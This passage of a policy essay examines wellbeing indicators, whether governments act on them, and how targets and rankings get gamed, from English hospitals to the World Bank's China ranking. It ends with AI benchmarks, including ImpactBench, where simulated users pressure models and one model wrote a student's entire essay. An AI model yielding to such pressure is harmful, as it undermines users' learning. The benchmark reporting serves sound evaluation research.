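| Behaviour | What people do, whatever they say | People may keep using a product out of habit or for lack of an alternative |

Independent surveys would need to be large to detect small changes in wellbeing. If a chatbot raised life satisfaction by 0.1 points for a million users for a year, the gain would be 100,000 WELLBYs, or £1.3 billion at the British value. But if answers typically vary by about two points from person to person, a study would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain. A survey of a few hundred users could find no effect even if the chatbot did very large good or equally large harm across all its users.

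In areas such as work and housing, behaviour is a useful check on reported satisfaction. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite research in which people who were less satisfied with their jobs or housing were more likely to leave them later. Whether people stop using a chatbot is a weaker test, because a person can be unhappy with how much they use it and still open it every evening. Whether they sleep enough, see friends or finish a course is better evidence. If users' ratings in an app rise while they see their friends less and an independent survey finds them no more satisfied with life, the app's ratings deserve the least trust, because the company chose whom to ask and when.

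## Do indicators change what governments do?

A good measure of life satisfaction can still lack uptake, meaning that governments don't use it in real decisions such as budgets and laws. People who build indicators often expect uptake to follow from good measurement. Their slogan is "What gets measured gets done", which Cobb and Rixford thought was only partly true because governments have often collected statistics and then ignored them.

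The answer also depends on what counts as using an indicator. A government can use one to make a decision, to understand a problem differently, or to justify a decision it has already made.

In the 1990s, Santa Monica, California, found that only 15 percent of its own vehicles ran on reduced-emission fuels, and it adopted a plan to reach 75 percent by 2000. This is a clear case of an indicator leading to a decision. But the city could act so easily because it owned the vehicles, and the share of cleaner vehicles does not directly measure an outcome such as how many residents have asthma. The unemployment rate is a better measure of how people live, but a city has much less power to change it.

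Changes in how people understand a problem are harder to trace because they can take decades. When Villermé and Farr found that death rates were higher in poor neighbourhoods, society did not change at once, but Cobb and Rixford consider their work a first step towards social security and minimum wages. In their more recent American example, Charles Murray used statistics in 1984 to argue that welfare programmes harmed the poor people they were supposed to help. Other scholars challenged his analysis, but the political debate still moved from whether to reform welfare to how to reform it.

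During the Cold War, American politicians justified military spending by claiming that the Soviet Union led in bombers and later in missiles. The United States was actually ahead, and Cobb and Rixford argue that public support for the spending came from a general fear of communism. Citing a number to justify a policy still has some value, because it gives opponents something to check. But a government can easily cite a health statistic when it announces clinics it already planned to build. Showing that an indicator affected a decision requires good reasons to think that officials would have decided differently without it.

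### Numbers without action and action without numbers

In the 1970s researchers developed scientific measures of noise and linked noise to stress. Governments did little about it, even though complaints about noisy neighbours, leaf blowers and barking dogs were among the most common that mayors and council members received. The measures had little connection with any political effort to reduce noise.

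Cobb and Rixford treat the long delay in acting on smoking as a similar case. They overstate the delay a little, because Congress required health warnings on cigarette packs in 1965. But the warnings were a mild step and came some fifteen years after the first strong studies.

The United States passed laws against water pollution before it had measured the problem well. Photographs of dead fish helped to get those laws passed, and decades later, in 1998, there was still little evidence on how polluted most of the country's rivers and lakes were. People also demanded cleaner air when their only evidence of pollution was watery eyes and children with asthma. Ozone measurements became useful when officials had to work out exactly which policies to adopt.

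Cobb and Rixford chose these cases to illustrate lessons, so the cases can't show how often statistics lead to action. But they suggest that indicators are better at helping a government design or adjust a policy than at persuading it to pursue one.

### How unemployment and crime rates gained influence

Judith Innes, a scholar of planning, studied unemployment and crime rates to learn how indicators influence important decisions. According to Cobb and Rixford, she argued that an indicator has to be relevant to the people it is meant to influence. Developing the indicator together can also give them a shared understanding of the problem. The assumptions behind that understanding then affect which solutions they consider.

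The unemployment rate fits this well. After the confused count in the 1930 census, the Depression forced the government to find out how many people lacked work, and statisticians developed a standard definition of unemployment and began using surveys. In 1946 Congress passed the Employment Act, which made high employment a federal goal. By then, politicians could argue about what to do without first settling what the number meant. The Council of Economic Advisers' monthly *Economic Indicators* goes to members of Congress, business leaders and the Federal Reserve, who all have some power over the economy.

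Crime rates gained influence with much weaker data. Before the 1970s, people treated the FBI's figures as authoritative, even though the figures missed unreported crimes and different places counted even homicides differently. The figures were official, regular and the only ones available, which was apparently enough to make them influential. Heavy use of an indicator is therefore poor evidence that it is valid.

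### New Zealand's wellbeing budgets

New Zealand's 2019 budget is probably the best candidate for a large national decision based on wellbeing measures. Mintrom, in *New Zealand's Wellbeing Budget*, reports that the government referred to more than 60 indicators in the Treasury's Living Standards Framework when developing it. Earlier budgets had funded mental health and addiction services only for people with the highest needs. The 2019 budget provided NZ$1.9 billion for mental health, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *The wellbeing budget and what it means for mental health* (2019). That included $455 million to give 325,000 people access to services.

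This was a real change of policy, but the indicators may not have caused it. A government inquiry had recommended wider access to mental health care in 2018, before the budget. The opposition National Party also claimed that a focus on wellbeing was nothing new. The indicators may have helped mental health compete for funding, but the government might well have spent the money anyway in response to the inquiry.

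New Zealand's *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020* then gave the approach a legal basis. Before each budget, the finance minister had to state the wellbeing objectives that would guide it and explain how they would support long-term wellbeing. The government later had to explain how the objectives had guided its decisions, and the Treasury had to publish a wellbeing report every four years. The government's 2023 budget document *Te Ara Toiora The Wellbeing Approach* described the approach as "embedded" in the public finance system.

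The law required ministers to explain their decisions but not to change them. It also let them choose any objective they considered good for long-term wellbeing. In 2024 a new government complied by declaring that its existing policy goals were also its wellbeing objectives.

The New Zealand Treasury recommended repeal the following January. Its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) cites an article by Derek Gill in a journal for public servants, which concluded that wellbeing budgeting had made no appreciable practical difference to major budget decisions, apart from a few small programmes. The Treasury also considered making the law stricter, for example by requiring objectives that people could later hold the government to. It preferred repeal partly because future governments would probably change or abolish stricter rules.

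Gill's conclusion is plausible, but weak evidence for ending the whole scheme. Most respondents to a 2018 consultation had supported the legal requirement for wellbeing objectives. The Treasury's own review panel found the consultation on the repeal inadequate because it had reached only public bodies.

New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2026) received royal assent on 1 April 2026 and was set to take effect on 1 July 2026, six years after the original duties began. Under it, governments can still choose to set wellbeing objectives but no longer have to. Mondale had hoped that a legal basis would protect social reporting from changes of government, but in New Zealand a new government repealed the requirement.

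### Britain's Green Book

The British Treasury's Green Book brings wellbeing closer to decisions, because officials use it to compare options for spending public money. They can include the monetary value of a gain in life satisfaction, but the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* explains that they first need a reasonably robust estimate of the policy's effect.

A national dashboard describes how the country is doing, while an appraisal estimates what would change if the government built a particular road or funded a particular clinic. Average life satisfaction alone isn't enough to make that estimate. The United Nations confused dashboards with appraisals in July when it reported that Britain tracks its 59 wellbeing indicators through the Green Book, which is the government's guidance on appraisal.

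Including wellbeing in an appraisal still doesn't guarantee that it affects the decision. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* explains that the department does not allocate money simply by ranking projects by their ratio of benefits to costs, and does not automatically reject a project whose estimated costs exceed its benefits. This is reasonable, because projects have different aims and some benefits are hard to price. But it means a wellbeing benefit can improve a project's ratio without changing which project gets the money. The best evidence that wellbeing estimates affect decisions would be cases where adding one changed the preferred option and ministers then chose the new option.

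The Green Book has at least survived a change of government. The Treasury introduced its wellbeing guidance in 2021 under the Conservatives, and Labour published a new edition of the main book in February 2026. *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the new edition is 40 percent shorter and aims to make investment more balanced between regions. In June the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told Parliament that this edition reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing (Hansard).

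### Wales and other national frameworks

Wales went further than New Zealand by placing duties on public bodies as well as ministers. Under its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, councils, health boards and others must work towards seven goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales, and consider the needs of future generations. National indicators track progress, and an independent commissioner advises public bodies and can review what they do.

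*Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, examined the Act's results after ten years and concluded that progress was mixed. Wales's Auditor General had found that the Act was changing conversations and influencing long-term planning, but had not produced the system-wide change its designers wanted. Some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration. This is better evidence that the Act changed officials' thinking than that it changed their decisions.

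Several witnesses told the committee it was hard to prove that the Act had caused any decision. In 2019, the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister gave environmental damage and cost as the reasons, and either might have been enough without the Act. The pandemic, Brexit and the rising cost of living also make comparisons over time hard to interpret. The Welsh government did not begin designing an evaluation until around the Act's tenth anniversary, and it could not promise that the next government would carry out the evaluation.

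Critics also complained that the Act lacked effective enforcement. The commissioner's office had about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The committee asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges, and to review the whole Act by June 2027. The Act remains in force, and in July the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) looked ahead to new wellbeing objectives from the new government.

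Bhutan has tried to check policies against its goals before adopting them. Its Gross National Happiness Commission had officials score draft policies on questions about equity, stress, the environment and other matters. In the best-known case, officials who had mostly favoured joining the World Trade Organization turned against it after scoring the proposal. If that account is right, the screening changed a decision, though talking through the consequences may have mattered as much as the scores. Bhutan dissolved the commission in 2022 and moved its work to other parts of the government.

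Canada has had a Quality of Life Framework since 2021, and its budgets have listed the areas of life that new policies are supposed to improve. These lists help explain what a policy is for, but officials can write them after choosing the policy. Australia published its Measuring What Matters framework in 2023 under its treasurer, Jim Chalmers. Yet The Point, an Australian news site, observed that Chalmers's budget speech in May 2026 still used GDP growth as the sign of a healthy economy. He told parliament that competition reforms could add $13 billion to GDP. One speech doesn't prove that the framework has no influence, but it suggests that a treasurer expects the public to recognise GDP.

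Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), the former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, are more positive. *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* connects Iceland's 39 wellbeing indicators with its 12 months of parental leave, and Scotland's indicators with a payment for poor children. The two leaders know what their ministers discussed, but they also have an interest in presenting their record well. Iceland had reserved part of its parental leave for fathers long before it had the indicators, so the indicators may have strengthened the case for a policy that many people already wanted.

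### What a public ranking did

The strongest evidence that an indicator can change what governments do comes from the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, which had little to do with wellbeing. It rated how quickly and cheaply a company could deal with regulations. The Bank published the first data in 2002 and began ranking all the countries it covered in 2006. It discontinued the index in 2021 after a scandal over its data. The index had no power to make countries change their rules.

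In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) studied how governments reacted to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. Leaders paid attention to it. Vladimir Putin ordered that Russia rise from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018, and Indonesia's president wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th. In February 2008, Albania's government asked the Bank to review a draft law protecting investors, and the law passed unanimously a month later.

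By 2015 about 50 countries had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13 places. Countries with committees also rose more after each reform, by about 1.03 places compared with 0.55. This suggests that the committees chose reforms that would improve their country's ranking. But governments already keen on deregulation were probably more likely to set up committees, and the researchers did not know when the committees had started.

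They therefore also tested whether reform sped up when the full ranking began. In 134 countries, they tracked the cost of starting a business, the number of procedures, the days it took and the minimum capital required. All four fell more after 2006 than before. But the rules had already been getting lighter, and once the researchers allowed for that trend, only cost and procedures still showed an extra fall, of about 5 percent and 2 percent respectively. Both estimates were only weakly significant. Every country entered the ranking at about the same time, so there was no unranked group for comparison. The Bank had also introduced its ratings gradually, which would make a sudden effect harder to detect.

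The best part of the study is an experiment with 150 investment professionals in the United States. All read the same four facts about an unnamed emerging economy, including growth of 7 percent and inflation of 6 percent. The researchers randomly told some that it ranked 30th for ease of doing business, told others it ranked 130th, and gave the rest no rank. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

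Those who saw a rank of 130 gave ratings about one point lower than those who saw a rank of 30 or no rank, and there was no clear difference between the latter two groups. Governments therefore had some reason to fear a bad rank, although a good one may have helped them less than they hoped. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because real investors have much more information than four facts and a ranking.

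All this is good evidence that public rankings can affect governments, but it doesn't show that businesses or citizens were better off. The index measured rules on paper, so a government could rise in the ranking by changing a rule that officials did not follow. Other researchers compared the index with company surveys and found that firms in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones.

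### Why some measures get used

The cases suggest several conditions that help an indicator get used, though there are too few of them to separate the effects precisely.

| Measure | What makes officials pay attention | How many numbers | Does it suggest what to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | Monthly publication and a legal goal | One | Partly, through economic policy |
| Doing Business index | A yearly public ranking | One rank, made from several scores | Yes, it identifies rules to change |
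| British wellbeing appraisal | Treasury rules for spending proposals | One unit | Yes, if a study has estimated the effect |
| New Zealand's wellbeing objectives | A law, until July 2026 | More than 60 indicators | Usually not |
| Welsh national indicators | A law and a commissioner | 50 | Usually not |

Indicators can change what governments do without a legal requirement to use them, and a legal requirement doesn't guarantee that they will. The World Bank influenced governments without one, and New Zealand's finance minister could meet one by relabelling existing goals. A rule probably works better if it applies when officials compare options, as the Green Book does, than if they only have to give an explanation afterwards.

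An indicator also needs an owner with a reason to keep publishing it and to draw attention to it. The first American movement had no institution responsible for a broad social report. The World Bank ran a large media campaign each year and had a team that helped countries choose reforms. In Britain, the What Works Centre for Wellbeing promoted the use of wellbeing evidence from 2014 until it closed in 2024. *In search of a single figure*, by three of the Centre's writers (Bignall-Donnelly, Hey and Martin, 2023), reported that the media covered wellbeing measures much less than GDP. Owners inside government matter too, since a ministry with a committee for improving a score has people responsible for responding when it drops.

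People notice changes in indicators more easily when there are few of them. Oregon's Benchmarks project began with 158 indicators, arranged by government programme, and grew to 272 over several years. The state's Progress Board then cut the list to 92 and rearranged it around the three main goals of the state's strategic plan. Long lists are hard to remember, but they are also hard to avoid when the people running each programme want their work represented. Short lists leave things out. Unions complained that the Doing Business index ignored the consequences of deregulation for workers, but the ranking was clear partly because it omitted such concerns.

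Finally, officials need some idea of what would change an indicator. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, American environmentalists pointed to estimates that known oil reserves would last only about 20 years, while consumer groups pointed to oil companies' high profits and falling drilling rates. To settle the argument, officials needed a better explanation of how the oil market worked, not more data, because the amount of oil a country can recover depends on how much effort companies put into extracting it.

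The World Bank avoided this difficulty by measuring governments' own rules. If a country scored badly because starting a company took 15 procedures, its ministers could abolish five of them. Loneliness is much harder to act on, because no minister controls it directly and its causes are less clear. The measures governments can use most easily may therefore be the ones least closely related to how people live.

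### When the numbers arrive

GDP has a large advantage over most measures of wellbeing because it is available sooner. Statistical offices publish it every quarter, often within weeks of the quarter's end, so a finance minister can consult it before the next budget. Several of the 31 indicators on the UN's dashboard arrive two to four years late on average, so a government could be voted out before it sees any effect of a new policy in them.

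Britain has responded by publishing some measures more often than others. The ONS expanded its national dashboard from 44 to 60 measures in 2023, but found it difficult to publish them all every quarter because the data arrive at different times. Since May 2026 it has updated the full dashboard once a year and a headline set of seven measures, including life satisfaction, every quarter. The quarterly updates keep some wellbeing figures in the news as often as GDP, while the annual update allows for measures that change more slowly.

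Faster publication can't solve the whole problem, because some of what indicators measure changes slowly. George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme said at a UN event in July that safety and happiness can shift from day to day, while changes in climate and natural capital take decades. Policy needs both kinds of measure, and he admitted that nobody had worked out how to combine the two timescales. A monthly figure for healthy life expectancy would mostly show noise, because the diseases that shorten lives develop over many years.

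The delay is more serious for AI because developers now release new models every few months. If a company replaces its main model every four months, it will release six new ones in two years and twelve in four. An indicator with that delay could still help a government judge how several years of AI use had affected the country, but not whether to restrict a particular model, because most people would already be using a later one by the time the figures arrived.

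## What happens to a number when someone gains from it?

Governments that wanted a better place in the World Bank's ranking could ease their rules on business, and many did. But anyone who gains from a better number can also try to game it, which means raising it without improving, or while harming, what it stands for.

The best-known account of this problem is Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell set out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

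One example is the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that police solve, which cities used to judge their police departments. Officers could inflate the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. They could also help a burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Jerome Skolnick, a sociologist whose research Campbell used, believed many of these confessions were false. A burglar who confessed to more crimes could end up with a shorter sentence, so the indicator had changed how the courts punished people.

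Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census more, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought this trust was justified, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always tried to tamper with them. Politicians had made little use of the census until recently. If he was right, an indicator's good record before anyone relies on it is weak evidence that it will stay accurate afterwards.

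The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar remark in 1975, and people often treat the two as one law. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he recalls it as a humorous aside at a conference in Sydney. Central banks had chosen which measures of the money supply to target based on their past relationships with the rest of the economy. Those relationships then broke down, most severely for the targeted measures. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control.

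Suppose a central bank limits one kind of deposit because its growth used to predict inflation. Savers may switch to a kind the limit doesn't cover. Nobody has cheated and the deposit figures are still accurate, but they no longer predict inflation. Goodhart's remark is about a relationship between two quantities, while Campbell's law is about people who have something to gain from a number, and also covers the damage to their work.

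### Four ways to raise a number

The simplest way to improve a number is to falsify the data. After President Nixon announced a crackdown on crime, police left some crimes out of their records. Campbell thought the crackdown's main effect was to corrupt the crime statistics.

Police also recorded serious offences as less serious ones, which amounts to changing a definition. Downgrading an offence is harder to prove than leaving it out of the records, because the line between two offences is often unclear.

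People can also shift their effort to whatever the indicator counts. A Soviet nail factory made the largest nails when planners judged it by the weight of its output, and the smallest when they judged it by the number of nails. The production figures could be accurate while builders went without the nails they needed.

Finally, people can select easy cases. When managers at an employment office rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on those who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

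A single programme can invite several kinds of gaming. In Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. They taught the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell also heard rumours of similar programmes that gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, or taught only the pupils who had done worst on it. Some of those pupils had probably just had a bad day and would have scored higher next time without any teaching.

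### Targets in English hospitals

From 2001 the British government published yearly star ratings for public health care organisations in England, and by the middle of the decade about 600 had one. Each rating drew on about 50 kinds of targets, of which a few mattered most. Managers of badly rated organisations risked public shaming and dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the results up to 2004 and compared England with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings.

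Reported performance in England improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004, even though more people used the departments. By the end of March 2003, almost nobody on England's waiting lists had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

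From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. After this became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

But inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of responses should fall gradually as the times get longer. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded times between eight and nine minutes as less than eight. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. Some classified fewer than 10 percent of emergency calls that way, and others more than 50 percent.

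Doctors reported that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency patient, and inspectors found that staff had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

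The most serious harm that Bevan and Hood describe happened at a large hospital that met its target for new eye patients without needing to falsify records. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Emergency care probably did get faster, though by less than the hospitals reported. In an independent survey, the share of emergency patients who said they left within four hours rose from 69 percent to 77 percent over the two years to 2004–05, and patients had no stake in the hospitals' ratings. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96 percent. Some of the gap between the survey and the official figure may come from patients misremembering how long they waited.

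The waiting lists also seem to have improved. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. These problems are serious, but they probably don't explain the difference between England and the rest of the United Kingdom. Nicholas Timmins, a journalist quoted by LSE, had no doubt that the regime worked by making managers focus on waiting times.

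Bevan and Hood were more cautious because nobody had checked the data systematically. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* explains that when the reported figures meet a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well or something else has got worse. Other researchers found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care, though this doesn't prove that critical care declined.

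Many patients got treatment sooner, but some others who needed follow-up care went blind. Working out the net effect would have required good measures, from before and after the ratings began, of the care that no target covered. Most of that care had no such measures.

### How China got its rank back

At the World Bank, the people who produced the Doing Business ranking altered the data themselves, whereas in England the organisations being rated had done so. Lawyers hired by the Bank reconstructed what happened by reviewing 80,000 documents and interviewing more than three dozen current and former employees (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*).

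China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials repeatedly complained to the Bank's leaders that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was then trying to raise more capital from its member countries, and China was one of the most important. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China's score had improved, but its rank had dropped to 85th because similar countries had improved more.

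A manager approved this version for printing on 16 October 2017. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, met the team to discuss how to raise China's rank. Staff calculated that including Hong Kong's data would lift China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. The staff also considered using only the better result of Beijing and Shanghai, but this would have raised other countries too.

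A small group then looked for data points where they could defend a different answer. They changed three, which concerned starting a business, legal rights in borrowing, and paying taxes. China's score rose by almost one point, and its rank rose seven places to 78th, the same as the year before.

Georgieva, who later became head of the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (quoted in Niepelt, *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*). The investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. These disputes are about who was responsible. The Bank's own earlier review had already confirmed that staff changed the data.

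In the 2020 edition, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score to move it ahead of Jordan on the list of most improved countries, although they had checked Jordan's data and found them correct. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on the subjects the ranking measured. A senior manager who distrusted Azerbaijan's government also ordered staff to leave out three of its reforms, and still thought the decision was right.

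The manager may have been sincere. But the Bank had no written rule about when to discount a suspicious reform, so employees who objected could not show that he had broken one. Many also feared for their jobs, and the team took its concerns to senior management only after he had left.

### Checking growth against night-time lights

Governments have an interest in reporting strong economic growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official GDP with satellite records of light at night to estimate how much governments exaggerate. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and governments cannot alter the satellite records.

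Using data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, Martinez compared how much reported GDP rose for a given increase in light in democracies and autocracies. It rose more in autocracies, which suggests that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. A Becker Friedman Institute summary of the same title gives the example of a government that reports true growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent. Over 20 years, the economy would grow by 49 percent, but the official figures would show 70 percent.

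The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many differences between economies that might make growth produce less light in autocracies. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez adds that the excess growth was concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Governments avoided inflating their trade figures, which outsiders can check. It is hard to see why a difference in lighting would produce this pattern.

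The satellite data have weaknesses too. According to *Lost in Translation?* (2025), the older satellites produced blurred images and made bright city centres look no brighter than dimmer suburbs. These errors matter less for whole countries than for villages or districts. But the 35 percent figure is an average, so it can't show whether any particular government lied.

### Why influential indices attract gaming

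The public rank made governments pay attention to Doing Business, but it also made the report worth gaming. Because the rank depended on a single overall score, a favorable change to any indicator could help, so the team working on China's rank could search all the indicators for the three answers that were easiest to defend. Ranks also make small differences look large. In this case, less than one point was worth seven places. A country can even improve and still drop, as China did in the draft, and its officials may honestly believe that the ranking is wrong. Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the previous edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the episode justified his concern about how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

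An ambulance manager who could lose their job over a target has a strong reason to improve the service, but also a strong reason to alter the records, which costs less than buying ambulances. The eight-minute cut-off adds to the temptation, because changing a few seconds in the record can turn a response of eight minutes and ten seconds from a failure into a success. The target also gives no one a reason to hurry once an ambulance is late, since a response that takes twenty minutes counts as the same failure.

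Lowering the stakes or removing the rankings would reduce gaming but would probably make the indicator easier to ignore. People who want an indicator to have influence therefore need to plan for gaming from the start.

### What protects a number

Different kinds of gaming require different defences, because some leave false records and others don't.

| Kind of gaming | Would an audit of the records find it? | What else could reveal it? |
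|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | Often | A separate survey |
| Changing definitions | Only if auditors compare how people apply the definition | A written definition that outsiders can check |
| Shifting effort | Usually not | Measures of the neglected work |
| Selecting easy cases | Usually not | Data on who got no help |

Audits have a good record of finding false data. Besides the spot checks at 41 trusts, auditors found that nine English trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, three of them for about three years or more, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. But Bevan and Hood complain that such audits were occasional and covered only part of the system. Ministers who claimed credit for shorter waits had little reason to pay for more audits.

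Having an independent organisation produce the number can help if it has nothing to gain from the result. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that contractors were teaching students the test answers. The ambulance services supplied the data that determined their own ratings, and an AI company that measures the benefits of its own product has a similar conflict of interest. A separate organisation can have one too, as the World Bank did when it ranked countries whose money and goodwill it wanted.

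Many statistical offices announce publication dates in advance and restrict who can see figures early. Machen and colleagues suggested that the World Bank similarly keep rankings within the team until they were final. If this rule had existed in 2017, the president's aides would have learned of China's drop too late to have it quietly reversed.

Another defence is to use several measures of the same thing. Campbell expected this to help, but noted that V. F. Ridgway, an earlier critic of performance measures, doubted it. Both views are reasonable, depending on how people use the extra measures. The patient survey and the satellite data were useful because nobody's job depended on them. If a government rewarded its governors for brighter nights, some would presumably install more street lamps. Rewarding people on a second measure may just give them two numbers to game, so it is better to keep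 at least one measure out of the rewards.

Bevan and Hood also recommend making checks less predictable. Officials would publish the general method in advance but reveal exactly what they had measured, and when, only afterwards. Speed cameras work in a similar way, since drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Bevan and Hood did not test this proposal, but the English experience gives it some indirect support, because hospitals could bring in extra staff for the measurement period only if they knew when it was. However, managers may think it unfair to lose their jobs over a standard they could not see.

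Random visits also give staff a chance to talk to the inspectors. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, which found that inspection teams nearly always got a useful tip from someone who worked at the home. At the World Bank, employees knew about the altered data for years before the investigation, so a safe way to report it might have achieved more than another statistical check.

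The Bank adopted several of these defences in Business Ready, which replaced Doing Business and first appeared in 2024. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that countries no longer get an overall score. They get separate scores for three broad areas and ten topics, and the Bank sorts them into five equal-sized groups for each. This removes the single rank that China's officials cared about, but a small change in score still matters a lot to a country near the boundary between two groups, as it does in the Human Development Index.

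For most questionnaires, the Bank consults three to five private experts in each country and usually takes the middle answer, so one extreme answer has little effect. Governments can fill in the questionnaires too, but the Bank uses their answers only as a check. A government might still change the result by pressuring most of the experts, much as the manager had suspected in Azerbaijan. The surveys of businesses, which cover between 150 and more than 1,000 firms in each country, would be harder to influence, but they take place only once every three years and leave out unregistered firms.

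The Bank also publishes its detailed data and tools for recalculating the scores, though critics writing in Asia Times still worry that Business Ready could repeat many of its predecessor's flaws. Outsiders can use the data to find mistakes in the calculations, but this would not necessarily have exposed what happened to China's rank in 2017. Staff changed the underlying answers, so anyone who recalculated the scores from the published data would also have got 78th place. Detecting a change like that requires a record of who altered each answer and when. The Bank's new system keeps one, but it will help only if the people who check it don't report to the managers who might want a different rank.

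## What is measured today about AI's effects on society?

In late 2026, researchers have many tests of what AI models can do and growing data on who uses them, but few measures of whether AI improves people's lives. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies that study their own products.

### Tests based on real jobs

Most benchmarks ask models questions with known answers. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, is closer to economic life. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote its tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which they rated its work at least as good. The best model at the time scored just under 50 percent, and by December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71 percent for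 its newest one. Models have improved a lot since then, so neither figure describes what AI can do now.

These scores are good evidence that AI can do parts of many jobs, but despite its name, GDPval doesn't measure AI's effect on GDP. Each of its tasks comes with complete instructions and ends with a finished piece of work. In a real job, someone also has to find out what is needed, check the result and act on it. A model could write a better care plan than a nurse, but the patient would be no better off if nobody on the ward had time to follow it.

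### Scoring how a chatbot treats its users

A newer kind of benchmark scores how a model behaves towards the person using it. HumanAgencyBench tests whether an assistant leaves important decisions to the user, and KORA covers risks to children. ImpactBench, released in October 2026 by a team centred on the MIT Media Lab, combines criteria from 26 benchmarks. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built it.

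After a two-day workshop, the team invited researchers and organisations to propose behaviours to test and to give evidence that each one matters for people's wellbeing. The team also adapted existing benchmarks and lists of harms. Claude Opus 5, a language model, turned this material into draft criteria, which experts on the team reviewed and revised. Of the final 809 criteria, 460 describe helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to spend time with other people, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as excessive flattery.

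The test itself has three steps, all of which rely on language models:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol writes three situations for each criterion, each with a teenage and an adult version.
2. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user and talks to the tested model for up to six turns. It has instructions to push for a failure, for instance by rejecting the first answer or mentioning a deadline.
3. GPT-5.6 Luna reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. The tested model passes if it showed a helpful behaviour or avoided a harmful one.

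With ten models, this produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7 percent of the relevant conversations, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1 percent. They also differed more in how often they avoided harmful behaviour (29.8 to 68.4 percent) than in how often they showed helpful behaviour (59.2 to 75.1 percent).

Learning had the worst results. Models supported it in 45.9 percent of conversations and avoided undermining it in 16.3 percent. In one case, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called the draft "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations. Privacy and security had the best results, at 80.6 and 72.8 percent.

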